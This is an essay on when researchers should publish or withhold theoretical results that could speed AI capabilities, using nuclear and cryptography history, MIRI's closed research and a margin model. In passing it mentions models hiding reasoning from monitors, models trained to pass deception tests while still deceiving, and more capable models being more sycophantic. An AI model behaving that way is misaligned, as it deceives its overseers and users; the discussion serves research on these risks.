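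Withholding results also revealed information. In June 1940 two Soviet physicists reported in *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits by itself. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project.

Ord (2022) cautions that the development of the atomic bomb might have gone differently a second time, so its history is more useful for suggesting dangers and strategies than for predicting what will happen with another technology. It does show that von Weizsäcker could reach an idea by thinking, while a measurement required tonnes of pure material. Theorems are more like ideas, since they can be reached by thinking.

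### Public cryptography, 1977 to 1981

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the encryption method now known as RSA. The user picks two large primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes their product $N$ and a number $e$. Anyone can then encrypt a message $m$, but only someone with the secret number $d$ can decrypt the result $c$:

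$$c = m^e \bmod N, \qquad m = c^d \bmod N$$

Here "mod $N$" means the remainder after dividing by $N$, and $d$ is chosen so that $ed$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=5$, $q=11$ and $e=3$, the secret number $d$ is 27. The message 2 becomes 8, and $8^{27}$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Anyone who can find $p$ and $q$ from $N$ can calculate $d$, so the system is secure only if factoring $N$ is hard.

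Advanced cryptography had previously belonged largely to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' society IEEE that researchers who presented such work at an upcoming conference might break arms export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. The MIT group stopped mailing copies of its paper for several months. Martin Hellman of Stanford still took part in the conference, but on a university lawyer's advice he presented his students' work himself.

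In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, began arguing in public that some cryptographic research could damage national security, and sought a way for the agency to review papers before publication. In 1981 a study group of academics recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors could send manuscripts to the NSA and refuse any changes it asked for. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would harm research that private citizens needed.

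The NSA objected to few of the papers it saw and could not enforce its objections. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption. Someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

The pressure delayed some papers by months and kept very little secret. Public research did make some foreign messages harder for the NSA to read, as the agency had feared. But it also gave banks, shops and ordinary people encryption they could examine and trust, and online commerce came to depend on it. The agency had weighed the loss to intelligence more heavily than the gain to everyone who needed protection.

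### Weaknesses in today's encryption, 2026

In 2026 the NSA had to deal with discoveries that weakened encryption. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

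By contrast, Anthropic had published another result on 30 November, a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the quantum-resistant methods themselves. According to Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*), the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten real systems. Publishing it therefore gave cryptographers years of warning and attackers almost nothing they could use.

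The New York Times reported that the NSA had intervened in the unpublished work. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, but found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports and said that it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The public accounts therefore conflict, and they don't establish whether any company paused its research.

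Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people should trust an encryption method because it has survived determined attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would mainly keep defenders ignorant. She has an interest in the field's growth because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but whether her argument holds depends on how far behind the adversaries are. If they can soon find the weaknesses themselves, a pause achieves little. If they could get them only by stealing the research, leaving the weaknesses undiscovered would protect people in a way that careful disclosure can't.

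Partial secrecy caused problems of its own. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rumours that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. In a message quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed but could not give details, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, could be at risk. A rival can learn from warnings like this that there is something to find and roughly where to look.

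The companies still had good reason to issue a warning. Suppose that an organisation's data must stay secret for $x$ years and that it needs $y$ years to change its encryption. Some of its data is exposed if a working attack arrives within

$$x + y$$

years, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them later. A hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs three years to switch is safe only if the attack is at least 13 years away. Withholding the method delays the attack, and announcing the danger encourages the hospital to switch sooner. The announcement of 5 December was an attempt to do both.

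### How long a secret can last

Other secrets in cryptography have lasted very different lengths of time. Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, discovered what is essentially RSA in 1973. The MIT group found it independently less than four years later, and GCHQ did not reveal its earlier discovery until 1997. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. The cipher that had become the US government's standard held up because IBM, which designed it in the first few years of that secrecy, had made it resistant to the attack.

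A simple model shows why the number of rivals matters. Suppose $n$ other groups are working independently, and each would take $\tau$ years on average to find the result, with a constant chance of success in each month. The probability that none of them finds it within $t$ years is

$$e^{-nt/\tau}$$

If each rival would take two years on average to find a withheld result independently, the result has a 78 percent chance of staying secret for six months with one rival, but only a 37 percent chance with four.

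The model assumes independence, which is optimistic when everyone uses similar tools. Two companies found weaknesses in the same period, and VandeHei reports that Google was also making progress, though less. If a general improvement in AI models made the discoveries possible, other developers will probably make them once their own models reach that level. In that case, the chance of rediscovery stays low for a while and then rises quickly. Something similar happened in 1939, when physicists in several countries heard about fission and did the same experiment.

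A result can stay secret after it is rediscovered if the second finder also keeps quiet, as both companies did. But an adversary that finds and exploits a weakness has no reason to announce it, so those withholding a result can't tell when secrecy has stopped protecting anyone. They should use the delay to repair what they can, and assume that an adversary may already have found the weakness.

### MIRI's closed research

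Some alignment researchers have also withheld theory. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a study by Katja Grace of whether Szilard had really foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger. His efforts to persuade other physicists had limited success. Three years later, MIRI adopted a strict policy for its own work. Its director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 update* (2018) that most new results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

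Soares was unsure whether successful alignment theory would also advance capabilities. He thought it might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory, and that it would be very hard to tell which in advance. In interval arithmetic, a computer gives a lower and an upper limit for each answer, such as 1.41 and 1.42 for the square root of 2. This controls errors but makes nothing faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning.

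Soares also gave a psychological reason for the policy, which was that MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could develop an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release. Soares expected the policy to substantially hurt recruitment, fundraising and feedback from outsiders. He also accepted that the longer MIRI waited to publish, the less time others would have to build on its results and the more likely they were to duplicate them. On balance, he predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

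MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) included Soares's verdict that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought a practical basis for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. Soares did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI gave up on it partly because progress had been too slow. In 2023 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI later explained that it did so because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

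Ambitious theory often fails, so this outcome doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, but it does make the policy almost impossible to evaluate. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished work contained anything dangerous. They also can't look for the flaw that Soares thought it might have or avoid its dead ends, and another group could now be repeating the project with no way of knowing it.

### Publishing by degrees

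In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggested that interpretability research with high potential to advance capabilities go first to a few trusted people and organisations, and that low-risk work be published widely. The intermediate options were specialist forums, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment, and then preprint servers and conferences, where most readers do not. Hobbhahn and Chan considered basic insights into networks the riskiest, because these can lead to new architectures, as happened with H3. Methods for detecting what a network represents seemed less risky to them, and further examples of known mechanisms hardly risky at all.

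One reason for caution is that a result can't be withdrawn from public knowledge once it is published. A few findings will probably have most of the impact, good or bad, so an author who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do. Publishing tests for deception carries a different risk, because developers might train models that pass those tests but still deceive in other ways.

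The margin model can be used to compare a limited release with publication. In the earlier example, a theorem that people used for safety with probability 0.1 and for capabilities with probability 0.3 widened the safety margin by 0.05 months. If circulating it privately cuts the probability of a capabilities use to 0.05, the margin grows by more than 0.05 months as long as the probability of a safety use stays above 0.0375. Private circulation can therefore be better for safety even if it prevents more than half of the safety uses, provided that the trusted readers keep the work to themselves.

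Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected it to reach such insights before it made AI safe, and thought researchers would then have to work in private. He favoured a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that closing research has real drawbacks, and thought it much more important to stop open publication of direct capabilities research than of interpretability research.

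No such network existed. In a discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, another supporter of closed research was asked how it would work beyond a single organisation, and could suggest only a website with approved readers, perhaps backed by legal agreements. Joliot's refusal shows that withholding results depends heavily on everyone agreeing to do it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly opposed secrecy that would paralyse the field. He wanted authors to ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without improving anyone's understanding of models, but thought tracing indirect effects was too hard to be worthwhile. He thought the choice of topic mattered more than whether to publish. Richard Ngo thought researchers should publish almost all interpretability work. He put its risks far down his list of worries, and suspected that objectors were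 following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities more than estimating consequences.

The evidence on foresight supports Nanda's doubt about tracing indirect effects. These effects could still be large, and Nanda himself expected that interpretability good enough to help alignment would also help capabilities. Another flaw in his test is that a deep insight into how networks learn would pass because it improves understanding, even though Hobbhahn and Chan considered this kind of result the most dangerous.

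### When publication helps defenders more

In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe analysed when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to enable it. This depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and on how well attackers and defenders can each understand and apply it. It also depends on whether publication leads more people to look for a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

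Attackers may find a software flaw without help, and the company that makes the software can usually write a patch and send it to every user. Security researchers therefore tend to tell the company privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had adopted conclusions from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held for AI.

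The encryption weaknesses of 2026 meet some of these conditions. A replacement exists, but many organisations have to install it, which takes far longer than 90 days. No fix could make cities immune to a fission bomb, though a government that read Joliot's paper could respond by investigating a bomb of its own.

Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data is not a product flaw that a company can patch. If it does harm, it does so by bringing powerful AI closer for every developer at once, and no update can reverse that. The closest thing to a defence is better alignment, which may take years, and publishing a result that mainly makes training cheaper does little to advance it. Withholding such a result may also do little if another company would find it within months or already uses it in secret. If a company is already using it, publication mainly helps the companies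 that are behind, which may intensify the race without improving the best models.

The same analysis favours publishing most theory about safety. A better way to supervise AI protects people only if developers use it, so every company that trains powerful models would need to know about it. Publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes, as they did in the first preprint on prover-estimator debate. If the work had stayed private, a company might have relied on a guarantee that did not hold.

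A few results in learning theory resemble the discovery of a software flaw. If a theorist proved that models trained in a common way can hide their reasoning from a widely used monitor, the result could be disclosed in a similar way. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so the theorist could warn them privately and publish a few months later. But the proof wouldn't show the companies how to build a monitor that works, and retraining a model is slower and less certain to succeed than patching a program. The companies also couldn't recall copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

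## Judging a theory project before and after it succeeds

A theorist has more room to change course when choosing a project than when deciding whether to publish the result. By the time of publication, other groups may be close to the same result, and withholding it may achieve little. Nobody can calculate the right choice of project, but a theorist can apply the evidence about uses, delays and secrecy by answering six questions, in order, as if the proof already existed.

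1. What would someone do differently if the result were true? The answer should name a person and a decision, such as an engineer who would set a different learning rate. OpenAI's theorem on matrix multiplication has no such answer yet outside theoretical work.
2. How many steps lie between the result and a training run? Each step needs someone to have another idea. If each has a one in three chance of happening within five years, the chance of use is 33 percent with one step and 4 percent with three.
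3. Who would use it first, and do they already want it? AI companies badly needed a cheaper way to tune large models before muP existed. The first theorists of debate had no such customer.
4. Would it lower the cost of capability, or only reveal or constrain behaviour? A better optimizer lowers the cost. A proof that models can hide their reasoning from a monitor reveals a danger. The law of reward over-optimization does some of both, so its discoverers would have had to guess which effect was larger.
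5. How soon would others find it? Two groups arrived at AdaGrad's method within about a year of each other.
6. Does the safety benefit need wide publication? A warning that only three companies could act on can go to those three, while a better way to supervise AI usually has to be public.

A theorist who finds at the start that nobody would act on the result can skip the remaining questions. Otherwise, the theorist can use the answers to roughly estimate the values in the margin model, in which a result changes the safety margin by $p_s s - p_c c$ months. The probabilities of use, $p_s$ and $p_c$, depend mostly on the number of steps and the likely users. The speed-ups, $s$ and $c$, depend mostly on the kind of effect and the speed of rival groups.

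The project may also fail, so the theorist should beforehand multiply both terms by the chance of success. A 10 percent chance reduces an expected gain of 0.5 months to 0.05, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. If the project succeeds, the theorist has reason to answer the questions again, because by then they know what the theorem covers and who has started asking about it.

### Risk sheets

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a 15-item questionnaire. Eight items concern how the work might make advanced AI safer, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else. Some items require a written answer, while others are boxes that authors tick if a warning sign applies.

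Two items are especially useful for theory. One requires authors to describe one way their work could speed up capabilities or bring danger closer, so the subject is hard to leave out. The other requires them to tick a box if the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including optimization, efficiency and scalability. Adam, muP and Chinchilla's rule would all have needed that tick, whereas the NeurIPS guidance exempts generic training algorithms.

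Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for several papers, including their own work on text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments quickly, the team had made a popular software library generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika disclosed this on the sheet as a contribution to capabilities but left the box for general goals empty, reasoning that other tools already gave similar speed-ups. They may well be right, but authors grade themselves on these sheets, and they can leave a box unticked by giving a plausible argument about what others would have done.

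Theory fares worse on the sheet's questions about usefulness than on those about danger. One box covers findings that "rest on strong theoretical assumptions" or that nobody has demonstrated on leading models, so almost every theorem in this field would get a tick there. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that deep learning has many plausible ideas and that untested ones have fairly low expected value. This is reasonable for proposed solutions but less so for impossibility results, which are meant to save people from testing something. The sheet also has no place for probabilities or months, and no rule for adding up the ticks. It is best for making sure that authors have considered a possible harm, and much weaker for comparing two projects.

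### Measuring whether a safety score is really a capabilities score

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and general capabilities. Both later worked on *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a large study of whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capabilities as progress on safety.

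They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of zero and a variance of one. Then they looked for the weights $w_j$, with squares adding up to one, that make the combined score

$$K_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

vary as much as possible between models, where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It captured about 71 percent of all the variation in the 12 tests, so a single number describes the models' general ability fairly well. This has held up since. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component accounts for 79 percent of the variation among frontier models on a different set of tests.

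The last step was to rank the models by $K$ and by a safety benchmark and compare the two rankings. With $m$ models and a difference of $d_i$ places for model $i$, the rank correlation (when there are no ties) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The correlation between models' ranking by capability and their ranking on a given test is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, it was 0.81, about the same as the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. For a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, it was −0.67, so the more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

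The choice of measure can matter more than the topic. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on exam questions, while another had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score tracks accuracy so closely because it adds a second term to the calibration error. For a model that is always equally confident and is right with probability $a$, that term is $a(1-a)$. If such a model is perfectly calibrated, it scores 0.09 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.24, which is worse, at 60 percent accuracy. A researcher who ranked models by this score would mostly be rewarding accuracy.

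These correlations have limits even for practical methods. Capable models may do well on a safety test even if a method that raises the score doesn't make models more capable. Testing whether it does requires applying the method to a single model and measuring its safety and capability scores before and after. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test measures safety well. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared seven safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour that models learned during reinforcement learning, and most of the benchmarks failed to predict it.

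Small samples can also mislead. Even when two rankings are unrelated, their correlation across $m$ models typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.2 for 26. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

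Most theorems can't be put through this test. A proof has no benchmark score, and nobody can run a model with and without it until someone has turned it into a method. Yang and Hu's 2020 theory of wide networks could be tested this way only after *Tensor Programs V* turned it into a tuning recipe, more than a year after the mathematics became public.

Ren and colleagues think verbal arguments are a poor guide to whether work is distinct from capabilities, and that researchers should measure instead. This conclusion would also count against the six questions. They point out that one can argue equally plausibly for either side of most topics, and that the measured correlations don't consistently match either side. But they didn't ask people to predict the correlations and score the predictions, so we don't know how poor a guide such arguments are. Theorists have only arguments to go on until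 a theorem has produced a method, which is a good reason to use wide ranges.

### Three invented projects

The following projects and most of the numbers are invented. Speed-ups are in months and assume the project succeeds. The last column gives the range from the worst combination of estimates to the best.

| Project | $p_s$ | $s$ | $p_c$ | $c$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter-transfer rule for sparse models | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.18 to +0.02 |
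| Lower bound on what a debate judge can verify | 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.5 to 2 | 0.02 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.17 to +0.60 |
| Solvable model of feature learning | 0.02 to 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | −0.98 to +0.78 |

A sparse model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A rule for copying hyperparameters from small sparse models to large ones would be used directly in training runs, so $p_c$ is high. A real case helps estimate $c$. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such a rule to choose the learning rate for a model with 155 billion weights at the Korean company Kakao. By their count, it spared them a search over wider models that would have taken $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The main run took $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 98 times as much compute as their small test runs, so the rule saved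 about 4 percent of the main run's compute. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, that saving is worth about six days, or 0.2 months.

Even six days is probably too high, because other groups were close to similar results. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (August 2025) derived a transfer rule for sparse models. Five months later, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) derived a broader one in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, and they name a third group that had been working independently on similar theory. Meta already had an in-house method for setting learning rates in its Llama 4 models. The theory may not even be necessary, since *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* also tested a simplified rule with no theoretical guarantee, and the learning rate transferred about as well.

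The verdict on this project therefore depends on $c$. If the rule brings dangerous capability forward by more than about a day, the change in the margin is negative whatever the other estimates in the table. The project hardly matters if companies already have something as good. A much larger $c$ would be right only if developers would otherwise train with settings as poor as the learning rate in GPT-3's recipe for small models, but a company about to spend millions on a training run has a strong reason to find good settings another way.

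The second project would prove that a judge with limited time can't reliably settle certain kinds of question, however the debaters argue. Developers could then avoid relying on debate for those questions, and researchers could stop looking for a protocol that handles them. Capabilities teams that hoped to use debate as a source of rewards would learn only which questions to avoid. Ren and colleagues found that scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets popular in research on supervising stronger models, have correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 with general capabilities. That is a good reason to be suspicious of a new debate method that raises those scores, but not of a proof that some method can't work.

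Here $s$ determines whether the change is positive. If the bound saves safety researchers more than 0.4 months, the change is positive whatever the other estimates in the table. But $s$ can also be negative. If the theorem assumes a judge unlike any real person or model, and people think it applies to debate in general, it could end useful work, as *Perceptrons* may have helped to do for neural networks. The theorist can reduce this risk by stating which assumptions a practical system might not satisfy. Someone considering the project should first ask a team that works on debate which result would lead them to change their plans.

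The third project is a simplified network for which a theorist can calculate exactly which features it learns and when. The same mathematics could help predict which behaviours survive further training or show how to train faster. With middling values ($p_s = 0.063$, $s = 2$, $p_c = 0.16$ and $c = 1$), the margin shrinks by about a day, which is too small to be meaningful when the range covers more than a month and a half. The probabilities of use, $p_s$ and $p_c$, matter most because each varies tenfold, while the speed-ups, $s$ and $c$, vary fourfold.

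Two cases give some reason to put $p_c$ in the upper part of its range. Jiang and colleagues justified their rule for sparse models with a theory of this kind, which describes training in a network with infinitely many infinitely large experts. Yang and Hu's theory of feature learning had its first important use in tuning. In both cases, the first thing developers could use from the theory was a way to save compute.

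This is the project to review again, and a good time to do so is when the theory first correctly predicts something new about a real language model. If the prediction is about the best learning rate or the most efficient data, $p_c$ might rise to 0.8, and the middling estimate would become a loss of about 0.7 months. If it is about which trained behaviours will last, $p_s$ might rise to 0.5, and the estimate would become a gain of about 0.8 months. The review should happen before the prediction is public, while the theorist can still choose what to develop and whom to tell. Another time to review the project would be at the plateau in capabilities that Murfet discussed with Filan.

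### How judgement goes wrong

People tend to favour their own field. Someone who has spent years on feature learning will think of ways it could help safety more easily than ways it could help a rival company. Even a modest bias can matter. Doubling the safety term and halving the capabilities term turns the solvable model's loss of a day into a gain of about five days. Ren and colleagues describe a related habit of treating work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. A simple precaution is to show someone in another field a description of the project, with names removed, and ask what they would use it for.

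People also remember successes more easily than failures. Suppose 200 theories of training have appeared and four of them, or 2 percent, led to a method that developers use. A theorist who can recall only ten of the 200, including all four successes, will think the rate is 40 percent. This error can lead people to overestimate a theory's benefits for safety as easily as its effect on capabilities. The theorist could correct it by finding out what became of every theory paper from one old conference session.

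A different problem arises when several groups hold the same result and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assume that everyone wants the best for the world and that their errors are independent. If each of $N$ groups has a probability $p$ of wrongly judging a harmful publication to be good, the probability that at least one publishes is

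$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose publication would do one unit of harm and each group's estimate has a standard error of one unit. Then $p$ is 16 percent. The chance of publication is about 50 percent with four groups and 82 percent with ten, although each group is usually right.

The reverse happens when each group has a veto. If ten co-authors must all agree to publish something that would do one unit of good, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one blocks it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people especially like to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else.

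Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group should imagine it is the only one in favour and ask whether it would still publish. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* calculates how much this helps people who can't talk to each other. In its example, 15 researchers each have a 75 percent chance of judging a paper correctly. If they all followed their own judgement, a harmful paper would come out 99 percent of the time. If they allow for the unilateralist's curse, each researcher with a favourable opinion publishes only about 15 percent of the time. A harmful paper still comes out about 43 percent of the time, and a good one stays unpublished about 18 percent of the time. If they decided by majority vote, they would make the wrong decision on either kind of paper less than 2 percent of the time.

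Voting is therefore much better than private caution, but it has two weaknesses for theorists. Explaining a dangerous result to 14 colleagues may itself leak it. Colleagues who have read the same papers and work on the same problems are also unlikely to err independently, so a vote corrects fewer errors than the calculation implies.

Fear of doing harm can also stop people from doing useful work. Hobbhahn and Chan noticed that newcomers to interpretability were sometimes paralysed by fear that their findings might be dangerous, and thought a first project was very unlikely to do much harm. Murfet told Filan that it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years. A researcher who gives up a promising safety project over a possible loss of a day makes that outcome slightly more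 likely.

### Why most researchers should not do this

There is a good case that most theorists should ignore all these estimates. Most theorems change nothing outside their field, so even a perfect forecast of their effect would usually be about zero. When the stakes are larger, the estimates are often too rough to show correctly whether the work helps or harms safety. For example, after an afternoon spent estimating the effect of the solvable model, the conclusion was that nobody can yet tell whether it helps or harms.

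Judging whether a project is dangerous could do harm if only conscientious people did it. Suppose half the theorists working on a problem care about safety, and they all drop it because it looks slightly dangerous. The other half would still solve it, perhaps a few months later, and would be less likely to look for its safety uses or warn anyone. The field may also lose the people whose judgement it most needed.

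Numbers can also make a bad argument look careful. A researcher who wants to do a project can usually find four reasonable guesses that support doing it, and may then feel less need to listen to objections. Supporters of measurement reply that researchers who make no estimates still guess at the consequences, and others can't inspect those guesses. That is a good reason to write the guesses down when a decision depends on them, but most theorems don't involve such a decision.

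A sensible compromise is for the theorist to spend five minutes considering whether anyone could use the result in a training run within about a year. If not, the theorist can carry on with the mathematics and reconsider if that changes. The full exercise is worth doing for theorists whose results developers could try at once, and for funders and research directors who choose whole programmes. A funder that records its estimates for 50 projects can check after five years whether they were any better than chance, while a theorist with three projects has too few to tell.
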